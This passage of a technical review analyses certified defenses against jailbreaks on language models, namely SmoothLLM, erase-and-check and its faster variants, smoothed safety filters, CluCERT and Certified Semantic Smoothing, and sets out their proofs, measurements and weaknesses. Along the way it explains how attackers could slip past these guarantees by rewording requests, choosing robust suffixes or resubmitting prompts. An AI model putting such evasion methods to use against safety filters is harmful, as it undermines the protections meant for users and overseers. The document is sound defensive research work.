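2. Take a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%. Each copy then gets 24 swaps, of which ten land in the suffix on average.
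3. Compute α. At least six swaps land in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93.
4. Choose N so that the DSP is at least 95%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra arrive at N = 10.

Ten copies are far more than their formula requires. With two copies, an attack gets through only if it survives in both, which happens at most 0.5% of the time if α is 0.93. The company would therefore reach 99.5% with one extra copy, and ten would give about 99.998%.

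The choice of perturbation matters more here than the choice of N. With patches, the fitted curve for Llama 2 levels off at 4.3% and falls to 5% only after 28 characters are changed. A patch in this example is 24 characters long, so patches can't give a certificate with ε = 0.05. PAIR's success rate also declined more slowly than GCG's and leveled off higher. Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that a defender facing PAIR needs a larger k or more copies, but more copies help only while α stays above one half.

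### What an estimated ε can cover

Kumarappan and Mehrotra argue that their certificate is more realistic because a guarantee is hard to trust if it rests on a condition that rarely holds. A security team can estimate ε from its own tests, decide how much risk to accept, and repeat the measurement for another model or attack. Setting ε = 0 recovers the strict version. Estimating ε is more honest than picking a small k and treating it as a fact, and it is a reasonable way to plan a defense against suffixes of a familiar type, since many attackers will reuse published ones.

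However, their bound doesn't match the earlier SmoothLLM results on the same model. For the 168-character prompts Robey and colleagues used, k = 6 and ε = 0.05 imply that at most 0.6% of attacks should get past two copies with 10% of their characters swapped. Robey and colleagues measured 3.1% on Llama 2.

Part of the gap comes from how Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε. Their fitted curve starts at about 31% with no changes, so most of the suffixes never worked, and these lower the average at every k. The curve falls to 4.4% at six changes. If both values are accurate, about one in seven working suffixes survives six changes, not one in twenty. Ten copies would still meet the company's 95% target with an ε of 0.14. For two copies, that ε predicts that 2.7% of working suffixes get through, while the measured figure is about 6% (3.1 out of 52).

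Judge errors may explain some of the rest, but another likely cause is that some suffixes are much harder to disrupt than others. The definition applies to a single suffix, whereas the measured ε is an average over hundreds. Suppose that one suffix in twenty survives all alterations and the other nineteen survive none. The average survival rate is 5%, which looks like ε = 0.05. Yet 5% of the attacks get through whether the defender runs two copies or a hundred, because the attacker wins every vote on the suffix that survives. The theorem remains true, but that suffix doesn't meet its condition. Very high guarantees such as 99.998% depend on every suffix being close to the average.

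The estimate also has the weaknesses of the test that produced it. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can make it impossible to compare attacks and defenses fairly. Sampling error is the smaller problem here. With 500 prompts, a measured rate of 5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.4% to 7.3%, while changing the judge can move the rate by tens of percentage points.

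Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that they tested only 7-billion-parameter models and that their fitted values may not carry over to other models or attacks. The defender has no measured ε for a new kind of attack, so the theorem gives no number until someone has collected and tested examples of it.

Even for GCG, the estimate describes suffixes that nobody selected for their ability to work after being altered. The paper assumes a non-adaptive attacker, who can't see the random seeds or adjust the suffix in response to the altered copies during a run. Such an attacker could still generate many suffixes on an open model, alter each one a few hundred times, and send only those that usually still work. For those suffixes, ε could be far above 0.05, and if it exceeded one half, adding more copies would help the attacker.

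## How does erase-and-check work, and what does it guarantee?

Erase-and-check deletes tokens from a prompt in every way that could undo an attacker's additions, and runs a safety filter on each result. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. Kumar and colleagues released it in September 2023, a month before SmoothLLM. Its guarantee holds regardless of how fragile the attack is, but covers only attacks that add tokens to a harmful request without changing the request.

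### The procedure and its proof

Suppose an attacker wants a phishing email and adds a three-word suffix to the request. For simplicity, each word counts as one token. The defender sets the maximum erase length, d, to 5, so the procedure checks the full prompt and then up to five shorter versions.

| Words erased | Version checked | Filter's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Write a phishing email hilt thou ordinary | Safe |
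| 1 | Write a phishing email hilt thou | Safe |
| 2 | Write a phishing email hilt | Safe |
| 3 | Write a phishing email | Harmful |

The filter misses the first three versions because of the suffix, but the fourth is the attacker's original request. The filter flags it, and the procedure stops and rejects the prompt. A harmless prompt must pass all d + 1 checks before the chat model answers it, so most of the extra computation goes to ordinary users' prompts.

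The guarantee follows from the fourth row. Let H(P) be 1 if the filter flags a prompt P and 0 if it doesn't, and let EC(P) be the same for the whole procedure. Theorem 1 of Kumar and colleagues is

E[EC(P + α)] ≥ E[H(P)] for every suffix α of at most d tokens,

where E is the average over a set of harmful requests P. The proof takes two steps. If α has at most d tokens, one of the erased versions of P + α is exactly P. If the filter flags P, the procedure must therefore flag P + α, so it catches at least as many attacked requests as the filter catches plain ones.

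This argument applies to each request separately, so it holds even if an attacker tailors a suffix to every request, studies the filter's weights and searches for as long as they like. It also holds if the filter is partly random. The probability that the filter flags P is then a lower bound on the probability that erase-and-check flags P with the suffix attached. To measure the guaranteed detection rate, the defender only needs to run the filter on plain harmful requests and count how many it flags, without collecting attacks or estimating a parameter like SmoothLLM's k.

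The certified detection rate of erase-and-check equals the share of harmful prompts that its filter flags. Kumar and colleagues built one filter by instructing Llama 2 to label prompts, and it flagged 92% of the 520 AdvBench requests. They built another by training DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and it flagged all 120 requests held back for testing. The certified rates are therefore 92% and 100%, whether the erase length is 5 or 500. Raising the erase length extends the guarantee to longer suffixes but doesn't improve the rate. A filter that flagged every prompt would also have a certified rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the false alarm rate.

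### The request must survive word for word

An attacker can get around the guarantee by rewording the request. If "a phishing email" becomes "a message that gets people to type in their bank password", no deletion restores the original wording. The theorem still applies to the new wording, but the guarantee is only as good as the filter's accuracy on it. Every certificate in this field has this problem. For erase-and-check, the 92% applies to requests phrased as in AdvBench, while an attacker would look for phrasings that the filter misses.

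In 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested erase-and-check on role-plays and other fluent jailbreaks. Across six open models, an average of 13.16% of the attacks succeeded with the defense and 13.33% without it. The rate was the same whether they allowed the defense to erase 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (about 198 tokens at 50%). They conclude that the harmful intent is spread through the whole prompt, so no deletion can isolate it.

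The conclusion is plausible, but this test is weak evidence for it. Pratap and colleagues erased only from the end, which leaves an opening role-play in place even if the harmful request appears word for word after it. Some of their results also don't fit the procedure. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, yet the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 0% to 4% on Gemma 4. Chance differences between runs could explain some of this. It is harder to explain why 91 jailbreaks got through when every version of the prompt counted as unsafe, because one unsafe version should have been enough to reject them.

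The theorem also leaves a small gap in practice because it treats a prompt as a list of tokens, while an attacker types text that the system then splits into tokens. If the attacker types a suffix directly against the last word, the two may merge. "Email" followed by "ing" could become the single token "emailing", and erasing it would remove part of the request. Kumar and colleagues convert each version back into text before checking it, which handles insertions that split a token but can't undo a merge. Erasing characters instead of tokens would fix the problem but require more checks.

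### Blocks and scattered tokens

The suffix is the simplest of three threat models that Kumar and colleagues consider. In the second, insertion, the attacker adds one unbroken block of tokens, α, anywhere in the request. The prompt becomes P₁ + α + P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the two parts of the request. Either part can be empty, so insertion includes suffixes and blocks placed before the request. In the third, infusion, the attacker adds single tokens at any positions in the request.

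The proof is the same in all three cases, as long as the procedure tries every deletion that could undo the attack. It tries erasing each block of up to d tokens for insertion, and each combination of up to d tokens for infusion. The certified rates stay at 92% and 100%, but the number of checks grows quickly. The counts below are for a 36-token prompt, made up of a 16-token request and 20 added tokens.

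| Threat model | Erase length | Formula for a prompt of n tokens | Checks for n = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 20 | d + 1 | 21 |
| One inserted block | 20 | 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 | 531 |
| Scattered tokens | 6 | C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | 2,391,496 |

At one millisecond per check, the checks in the last row would take 40 minutes. They still wouldn't cover this attack, because an erase length of 6 protects against at most six added tokens. Covering all 20 would take about 55 billion checks. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered tokens in this way, and they included this threat model to show that the method could adapt to new threats.

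The number of checks can also depend on the length of the prompt. For a 200-token prompt, the suffix procedure with d = 20 still needs 21 checks, and the block procedure needs 3,811. Checking for scattered tokens with d = 6 would need about 85 billion.

In principle, the block procedure can handle some jailbreaks in ordinary language. If a 300-token role-play comes before a 16-token harmful request stated word for word, an erase length of 300 is enough to recover the request. This takes about 50,000 checks. However, many jailbreaks have text on both sides of the request, which makes two blocks. Kumar and colleagues extend the procedure to k blocks, but the number of checks then grows roughly as (nd)ᵏ. They tried two blocks on only 30 safe prompts, erasing at most six tokens per block, and found that false alarms and running time rose much faster than with one block.

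### False alarms add up

Because one flag is enough to reject a prompt, every extra check is another chance to reject a harmless one. Suppose the filter wrongly flags each version of a safe prompt with probability f, independently of the others. Over m checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 1%, this gives a false-alarm rate of 19% for the suffix procedure's 21 checks and 99.5% for the block procedure's 531. The real rates are lower because the versions overlap heavily, so a filter that passes one is likely to pass the next. Even so, raising the erase length can never reduce false alarms.

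Kumar and colleagues designed both filters to avoid flagging fragments of safe prompts. They told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear, or too short and incomplete. They trained DistilBERT on truncated versions of safe prompts, all labeled safe. They didn't train it on truncated harmful requests, since part of a harmful request may be harmless.

Some false alarms are unavoidable even with a perfect filter. Suppose an employer asks, "Write a phishing email awareness quiz for our staff." Erasing the last five words leaves "Write a phishing email", which the filter should flag, so the procedure rejects the whole prompt. It has to, because the theorem covers every possible suffix, including one that makes the request harmless. Chen and colleagues give a related example, in which the added words tell the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. The full prompt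 is arguably safe, but erase-and-check has to reject it if the filter flags the request alone.

Kumar and colleagues don't certify that safe prompts will pass, arguing that nobody would attack their own harmless prompt to get it rejected. This holds if the user wrote the whole prompt. But if the prompt includes a web page or document from someone else, that person could plant a harmful sentence there to make the system reject the prompt.

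### Why not take a majority vote?

Randomized smoothing would accept or reject the prompt by majority, which would reduce false alarms. Kumar and colleagues work out what that would do to the guarantee. They keep the same shortened versions as in the suffix procedure, but reject the prompt only if the filter flags more than half of them. Their Theorem 2 limits the longest suffix this vote could certify to

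min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋),

where s is the number of versions of the plain request that the filter flags. With an erase length of 20, the vote can't certify a suffix of more than 10 tokens, whereas erase-and-check covers all 20.

The d/2 limit comes from the versions that still contain part of the suffix. If the suffix has 11 tokens, 11 of the 21 versions contain at least one of them. In the worst case the filter labels all 11 safe, so the majority label is safe.

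The other limit, s − 1, is often stricter. Every version without suffix tokens, except the full request, is the request with its end cut off, and the vote succeeds only if the filter flags many of these fragments. A 16-token request has only 16 non-empty versions, including the full request, so the vote can never certify a suffix of 16 tokens or more, whatever the erase length. On 50 AdvBench requests, Kumar and colleagues found that even this upper limit fell well below erase-and-check's certified rate for suffixes of meaningful length.

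Smoothing uses a majority vote because it usually has to protect every label equally. For example, an attack must not change a film review's label from positive to negative, or the reverse. Erase-and-check protects only the label "harmful", so it can flag a harmful prompt if the filter catches just one version with the attack erased. This also causes more false alarms on safe prompts.

### The 2023 results used short, easy prompts

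With suffixes and an erase length of 20, the Llama 2 filter passed 97% of 520 safe prompts, and DistilBERT passed 98% of 120. DistilBERT was also up to 20 times faster. Llama 2 did worse with inserted blocks, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at an erase length of 12 because its accuracy and speed had fallen too far. DistilBERT held up better, as these results on one A100 GPU show:

| Threat model | Erase length | Safe prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
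|---|---|---|---|
| One inserted block | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| One inserted block | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Scattered tokens | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Scattered tokens | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Scattered tokens | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

The running time for blocks hardly changes between erase lengths of 10 and 30 because the prompts are short. The safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens and the harmful ones about 16, and none had more than 33. A 14-token prompt contains only 105 blocks, so a higher limit adds almost nothing to check. The 28 seconds for scattered tokens also comes from clean prompts of this length. A 14-token prompt needs 6,476 checks with d = 6, about 370 times fewer than the 36-token prompt in the earlier example. The short prompts may also make the false-alarm rates too low, since a longer prompt has more versions that the filter could wrongly flag.

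The safe prompts were also easy to tell from the harmful ones. Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for safe and useful prompts, which included questions about Marie Curie, Halloween traditions and solar energy. A classifier could separate these from AdvBench's requests about bombs and fraud largely by topic. A harder test would include harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

DistilBERT's certified rate of 100% has a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues trained it on 400 AdvBench requests and tested it on the other 120. AdvBench is so repetitive that many test requests probably had near-copies in the training set. Even without this overlap, a perfect score on 120 requests is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. The Llama 2 result doesn't depend on training examples, and Kumar and colleagues averaged it over 60,000 samples to remove the effect of randomness in the model's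 answers. But Llama 2 misses 8% of plain requests, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those, even with a one-token suffix.

### An independent test

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) ran erase-and-check in *JailbreakBench* with an erase length of 20 and a different classifier, Meta's Llama Guard. They replayed attacks tuned on undefended models, an approach they call possibly the simplest type of evaluation. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, without and with the defense.

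| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80 → 17 | 3 → 1 | 47 → 3 | 4 → 2 |
| PAIR | 69 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 71 → 2 | 34 → 1 |
| Handwritten role-play | 90 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Written prompt with random-search suffix | 89 → 24 | 90 → 25 | 93 → 8 | 78 → 10 |

Chao and colleagues conclude that erase-and-check appeared to be the most solid of the three defenses in their main comparison, ahead of SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter. But on Vicuna, it did worse against the kind of attack its theorem covers than against one the theorem doesn't cover. GCG, which adds a suffix to an unchanged request and so falls under the theorem, succeeded in 17% of attacks. None of the attacks succeeded with PAIR, which rewrites the request and so falls outside the theorem. Against GCG, erase-and-check also did worse on average than either of the other defenses.

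The classifier probably explains both results. Erasing the suffix doesn't help if Llama Guard misses the plain request, and it isn't needed if Llama Guard recognizes the full PAIR prompt as harmful. Chao and colleagues didn't test Llama Guard without erasing, so their results don't show how much the procedure contributed beyond the classifier.

Chao and colleagues tested for false alarms with harder examples than Kumar and colleagues used. They wrote 100 harmless requests on the same topics as their harmful ones, such as a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations. None of the defenses substantially raised the refusal rate on Vicuna or Llama 2, though Llama 2 already refused more than 60% of these requests without any defense. LlamaGuard's leniency may have helped keep false alarms low. When Chao and colleagues compared its judgments of 300 prompts and answers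 with those of human experts, it missed 60.9% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. A lenient filter causes few false alarms, but under Theorem 1 it also gives a low certified rate.

### Checking fewer versions

Kumar and colleagues also propose three faster variants, which search for a harmful version without checking every version. They tested these with the DistilBERT filter against a form of GCG they had adapted to make the filter label prompts "safe". Without any erasing, 20-token suffixes fooled the filter every time.

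RandEC checks the full prompt and a random sample of the shortened versions. With an erase length of 20 and a 30% sample, it checks six shortened versions instead of 20. It caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. It can't reject more safe prompts than the full procedure, since it checks a subset of the same versions.

The detection rate is higher than sampling alone would explain. Only one of the 20 shortened versions is the exact original request, and a 30% sample includes it 30% of the time. In most of the successful cases, the filter must have flagged a version that still had part of the suffix or had lost the end of the request. Like SmoothLLM, RandEC benefits from the brittleness of GCG suffixes and is weaker against sturdier ones.

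Kumar and colleagues state that RandEC has no certificate because it doesn't check every version. It still has a weak guarantee if the defender draws a new sample for each prompt. In that case, its chance of catching an attack is at least 30% of the filter's accuracy on plain requests. This offers little protection against an attacker who can resubmit the same prompt. If each attempt has a 70% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts will succeed 97% of the time.

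GreedyEC removes one token at a time:

1. Delete each token in turn and record how harmful the filter scores the remaining text.
2. Keep the version with the highest harmful score.
3. Reject the prompt if that score is above the score for "safe". Otherwise, repeat from step 1 with the shortened prompt.

With nine rounds, GreedyEC caught more than 94% of attacked prompts in under 0.06 seconds each and rejected fewer than 4% of safe ones. It doesn't require knowing where the attacker put the extra tokens. On a 36-token prompt, nine rounds take up to 288 checks. That is far fewer than the certified procedure needs for scattered tokens and about half what it needs for a block, but many more than the 21 it needs for a suffix. A defender worried only about suffixes would do better with the certified procedure.

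Nine deletions can't remove a suffix of 20 tokens, so GreedyEC also relies on the suffix losing its effect when some of its tokens are deleted. GreedyEC has no certificate because the best deletion in one round may not lead toward the original request. An attacker could choose tokens that make the search delete parts of the request and leave the suffix in place.

GradEC replaces the search with an optimization. Inside the filter, each token is a list of numbers called an embedding, ωᵢ. GradEC multiplies each embedding by a weight mᵢ between 0 (erased) and 1 (kept), and uses the filter's gradients to minimize

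Loss(filter(m₁ω₁, …, mₙωₙ), harmful).

After each step of gradient descent, the gradient-based variant of erase-and-check rounds its token weights to 0 or 1, turns the remaining tokens back into text and runs the filter on the result. After 100 steps, it caught 76% of attacked prompts in under 0.4 seconds per prompt, making it slower and less effective than the other two variants. It has no certificate because gradient descent can miss a harmful version of the prompt.

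Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac, in *Explain - Delete - Defend*, describe certified erase-and-check as too slow for real-time use and replace its exhaustive search with a single deletion. They estimate how much each token influences the safety filter's output, erase the most influential tokens and run the filter once more. The erase-and-check proof doesn't carry over to this method, because it relies on the exhaustive search to ensure that the filter sees the original request.

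*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) tries to find and remove the adversarial suffix. It criticizes erase-and-check for running the defended language model many times and says the number of runs grows exponentially. The growth is exponential only when the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt. In the suffix procedure, the number of checks grows in proportion to the erase length, and a small classifier such as DistilBERT can do all of them instead of the defended model. The paper also criticizes the limits of the guarantee, which is fair because an attacker can get outside them by adding more tokens, or more separate blocks of tokens, than the defender allowed for.

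Kumar and colleagues suggested extending certificates to attackers who also change the harmful request. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) attempts this by returning to smoothing. It separates the tokens that carry a prompt's meaning from those that only structure it, and classifies many copies that each keep a random selection of the meaningful ones. As with random masking, keeping fewer tokens makes it easier to avoid the attacker's changes but leaves the classifier less text to judge, so the defender has to search for the number to keep.

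## How large are certificates that assume nothing about the attack?

Certificates that let an attacker change any part of a prompt, including the harmful request itself, cover changes to only a few tokens. Chen and colleagues prove such certificates for safety filters that average their verdicts over randomly altered copies of the prompt. On harmful requests from AdvBench, their filter built on GPT-4o has an average certified radius of about two replaced tokens. A Llama 3 filter reaches six or seven in a restricted setting where the attacker can change only the later part of a padded prompt. For comparison, a GCG suffix usually has 20 tokens. Papers on two newer methods report larger radii, but their proofs don't support those numbers.

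### The worst filter that fits the evidence

The smoothed filter makes randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs an ordinary safety filter on each, and averages the labels (1 for harmful, 0 for safe). It flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold τ. Let p_A be the average on the original harmful prompt. The certificate is a lower bound, p_adv, on the average after an attacker replaces any d tokens. If p_adv is at least τ, no such attack gets the prompt past the filter.

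Nobody can work out how a large language model would label every possible copy. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the filter as unknown except for p_A, and calculate how far the average would fall for the worst filter with this p_A.

Each possible copy z has one probability of arising from the original prompt, p(z | x), and another of arising from the attacked prompt, p(z | x_adv). If the filter flags z, this adds p(z | x) to the original average and p(z | x_adv) to the attacked one. The worst filter has to collect exactly p_A on the original prompt while collecting as little as possible on the attacked prompt. This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with items of different weights and values. Here the capacity is p_A, the weight of a copy is p(z | x), and its value is p(z | x_adv), which the worst filter wants to keep low. The solution is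 simple:

1. For each copy, compute the ratio p(z | x_adv) / p(z | x).
2. Sort the copies from the lowest ratio to the highest.
3. Flag copies in this order until their weights add up to p_A, counting only part of the last one if necessary.
4. Add up the values of the flagged copies. The total is p_adv.

With Gaussian noise, the same procedure gives the image certificate of Cohen and colleagues. For text, any d replacements produce the same set of ratios and weights, regardless of which tokens the attacker replaces or what replaces them, so one calculation covers every attack of that size.

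Chen and colleagues call this bound black-box tight. The procedure constructs a filter that has the observed p_A and falls exactly to the bound, so no method that uses only p_A can guarantee more. A real filter is probably much more robust than the constructed one, but proving that would require more information about the real filter. Chen and colleagues suggest using its averages on several related prompts, or a limit on how sharply its scores can change, and leave both for future work. They also show that the bound can improve if the filter outputs only 0 or 1. Computing this improved bound exactly would require searching through too many copies, so they don't use it in their experiments.

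### The bound for random masking

Random masking independently replaces each token with a blank with probability β. Suppose the attacker has changed d tokens. A copy with blanks at all d positions is equally likely to come from either prompt, so its ratio is 1. A copy that shows an original token at any of those positions can't have come from the attacked prompt, so its ratio is 0. A copy of the original prompt has blanks at all d positions with probability β^d, so it has a ratio of 0 with probability 1 − β^d.

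The worst filter flags the copies with a ratio of 0 first, since they contribute nothing after the attack. They can absorb up to 1 − β^d of p_A, and only the rest is sure to survive:

p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.9 and a threshold of one half, two changes can lower the probability that the filter flags a copy by at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so p_A has to be at least 0.69. Six changes can lower that probability by 0.47, which raises the requirement to about 0.97. Seven can lower it by 0.52, so the filter can't be certified even if it flags every copy of the original prompt.

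These requirements are hard to meet because masking 90% of a 16-token request leaves one or two tokens on average. About 19% of the copies are blank, and another 33% have a single token. A filter that needs at least two tokens to recognize the request would flag at most 49% of the copies, so it would miss the request even without an attack.

### A threshold close to zero

Chen and colleagues mask only 10% of the tokens in their main experiments, which leaves most requests readable. Their filters then flag about 95% of the masked copies on average. But a single change can lower this average by up to 0.9, so a threshold of one half gives no certificate. They get one by lowering the threshold to 0.000046, so the smoothed filter rejects a prompt if the underlying filter would flag about one copy in 22,000.

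The table shows how much the radii depend on this choice. Each is an average over 50 AdvBench requests and three filters, built on Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-4o.

| Threshold | Average radius, masking | Average radius, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Even with more masking, at β = 0.9, a majority vote could not have certified any of the Llama 3 filter's 50 requests against a single changed token. The filter's average radius was only 0.12, even with the very low threshold, so the 50 radii add up to 6. At that threshold, just one request with p_A = 0.6, the minimum for certifying one change by majority, would have had a radius of 8.

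With a threshold this low, a few harmful-looking versions are enough to reject the prompt, as in erase-and-check, so false alarms become the main worry. Chen and colleagues instructed their filters to label unclear requests safe. They then ran the filters on 100,000 altered copies of each prompt in a harmless set from MT-Bench, a collection of test questions for chat models. If a filter flags none of a prompt's 100,000 copies, its true flagging rate for such copies is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. They based the threshold on this bound, but acknowledge that they chose it using these same prompts, so the result doesn't establish a false-alarm rate for other prompts.

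Harmless prompts that sound dangerous could easily exceed the threshold. For example, with β = 0.1, masking blanks both of the last two words of "How do I kill a Python process?" in 1% of copies. Chen and colleagues use a second model to repair each copy before it goes to the filter. If that model filled the two blanks with words for a person once in 200 tries, the smoothed filter would reject the question.

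Applying the threshold to a live prompt also takes a lot of computation. If a prompt is exactly at the threshold, the defender needs 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of seeing even one flag.

The low threshold makes sense only for a filter. Chen and colleagues' method can also certify a chat model's answers, by averaging a judge's verdicts on whether they are safe. But with the same threshold, the certificate would guarantee a safe answer only 0.0046% of the time.

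### Two tokens, or four characters

Chen and colleagues certified four filters, each made by instructing a language model to label prompts. They tested the same 50 requests, making a million copies of each and altering 10% of the text in every copy. Besides masking, they tried replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary and replacing characters as SmoothLLM does. The 99% confidence level applies to each request's radius separately.

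| Type of noise | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Random tokens | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| Random characters (in characters) | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

The bottom row looks better only because it is measured in characters. An attacker who rewrites a single five-letter word exceeds the best average in that row. These figures are for a filter applied to text with SmoothLLM's kind of noise, whereas SmoothLLM itself takes a vote over a chat model's answers. Their clear advantage over Robey and colleagues' formula is that the defender measures p_A directly and needs no assumption about k.

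Chen and colleagues prove that random replacement gives at least as strong a certificate as masking for the same p_A, as long as β isn't extremely close to 1. Filling the blanks in a masked copy with random tokens produces a randomly replaced copy, so random replacement can't make the original and attacked prompts any easier to tell apart. The advantage nearly disappears with a real vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They compared the two methods at 12 combinations of β and p_A, and the radii differed at only one, where p_A was 0.93754, just under the 0.937546 that masking needs to certify a second change. In the experiments, masking often did better because its blanks show the repair model which words are missing.

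Short requests also limit the radius. Replacing two or three words in a request for bomb-building instructions can turn it into a harmless request, which a good filter should let through. For each of the 50 requests, Chen and colleagues estimated the smallest number of tokens whose removal would make it harmless. By their estimates, a filter that always judged correctly could have an average radius of at most 2.12 tokens, close to GPT-4o's 2.02.

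A larger radius isn't always an improvement. When GPT-4o repaired the masked copies for the Llama 3 filter, the average radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76, above the estimated limit. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can use context to rebuild a harmful-looking request even after the words that made it harmful are masked. The certificate may therefore cover some harmless prompts, which the filter is certain to reject.

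This limit doesn't justify the weak protection against suffixes, because a suffix usually leaves every harmful word in place. The certificate counts only replaced tokens, so it doesn't distinguish a change that removes the harm from one that hides it.

Chen and colleagues also repeated each request several times within one prompt, so that masking a word in one place mattered less. With 25% masking on Llama 3, the average radius rose from 1.44 for a single request to 4.20 for two repetitions and 6.84 for five, but an attacker has no reason to repeat a request this way.

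### What 6.41 tokens means for a suffix

A suffix adds tokens, but the certificate covers only replacements. Chen and colleagues therefore pad the prompt so that an attack replaces tokens instead of adding them. They keep the first ten tokens of the request fixed, append 20 repetitions of a padding string, and apply noise to everything after the first ten tokens. The attacker can replace tokens in this noisy region but can't change the fixed tokens, which in AdvBench often contain most of the request.

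The table gives the average radii for the Llama 3 filter. The bottom row, derived from the masking bound, gives the largest radius any filter could reach at the same threshold.

| Type of noise | 10% altered | 25% altered | 50% altered | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 3.87 | 6.57 | 12.35 | Unlimited |
| Random tokens | 3.72 | 6.41 | 11.47 | Unlimited |
| Random characters (in characters) | 2.93 | 5.26 | 7.13 | Unlimited |
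| Highest possible with masking | 4 | 7 | 14 | Unlimited |

At the default setting of 25%, random tokens give the certificate of 6.41 tokens reported in Chen and colleagues' abstract, which covers about a third of a 20-token suffix. The filter is already close to the ceiling at this setting, so a better language model would hardly help. Covering all 20 tokens at the same threshold would require masking at least 61% of the noisy region and a filter that flags practically every copy.

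The unlimited radius in the last column is a reason for caution about this setting. If the noise removes everything after the tenth token, text there can't affect the filter, whether an attacker or a harmless user wrote it. If each word is one token, the filter would read "Write a short tutorial on how to make a bomb shelter" without its last word. It would also miss any harmful request that followed ten harmless tokens. Chen and colleagues warn against choosing settings just to enlarge the radius.

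They don't compare their suffix results directly with erase-and-check because the permitted changes differ. Still, erase-and-check is clearly the better choice for a defender who expects a suffix on an otherwise unchanged request. It covers all 20 tokens with 21 runs of the filter, whereas the smoothed filter covers about six tokens and needs tens of thousands of runs. Smoothing offers extra protection only if the attacker also changes tokens within the noisy part of the request.

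### CluCERT

More readable copies might help if heavy damage to the copies is the problem. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) replaces random words with synonyms and discards copies whose meaning has drifted.

1. Ask a language model which words in the text matter most, and keep a fixed number of them.
2. Make 1,000 copies of this shortened text, replacing random words with synonyms.
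3. Group the copies by similarity of meaning and keep only the largest group.
4. Classify the remaining copies, count the votes, and compute a radius.

With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, CluCERT's average reported radius was 1.58 words on film reviews, 3.51 on news items and 1.16 on mathematical word problems. RanMASK, the older masking method, reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same shortened texts. Most of the gain remained when CluCERT didn't group the copies, with radii of 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05. CluCERT was about 6.8 times faster than a method that has a language model fill in blanks, because it takes its synonyms from a ready-made list.

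The CluCERT abstract mentions experiments on jailbreak defense, but the paper reports none. Its attack tests use misspellings and word swaps against classifiers of film reviews and news. On film reviews, one such attack succeeded 41.3% of the time against CluCERT and 52.3% against RanMASK.

A more basic problem is that the certificate's proof describes a different procedure. It assumes that copies of the original and attacked texts are identical whenever the random replacements cover every changed word. This is true when the replacements are blanks, but synonyms depend on the word they replace. In an example from Wang and colleagues, changing "thoughtful" to "polite" in an airline review changes the model's verdict from positive to mixed. A copy of the original might replace "thoughtful" with "considerate", while a copy of the altered review might replace "polite" with "courteous". The two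 copies still differ, so they might get different labels. SAFER avoids this problem by calculating how much the two words' synonym lists overlap.

Wang and colleagues also lower the bound on the damage by multiplying the worst-case loss from masking by γ, the chance that the label changes when at least one altered word remains visible. In the worst case, γ is 1. They set it to the share of votes for the winning label on the clean text, on the assumption that the label is roughly independent of whether an altered word remains. With two labels and 80% of the vote, this raises the loss that the certificate tolerates from 0.30 to 0.375. The assumption is doubtful under attack, because an attacker chooses words like "thoughtful" for their effect on the label.

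The other two steps add gaps too. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but changing one word of the full text could lead the language model to keep a different set of words. An attack could also change which group of copies is largest. Wang and colleagues prove that grouping increases the computed radius if it strengthens the winning label's lead, but they don't prove that the vote within the largest group is robust. CluCERT may be a useful empirical defense for text classifiers, but its radii aren't guarantees against arbitrary word changes.

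### Certified Semantic Smoothing

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* reports much larger radii for jailbreaks, averaging 14.6 tokens against GCG. Its method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, makes copies of the user's message and hides random tokens in each by preventing the model from attending to them, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. The model labels each copy as one to refuse or to answer, and the method uses the majority label.

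The method first fine-tunes the model to cope with missing words, using prompts with random parts hidden, each labeled safe or harmful. The paper calls this noise-augmented alignment tuning. With Llama 3 8B and 70% of the user's tokens kept, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while reported accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%.

The certificate uses the same idea as the masking bound. If a message has N tokens, the attacker changes r of them, and each copy keeps k, a copy contains no changed tokens with probability

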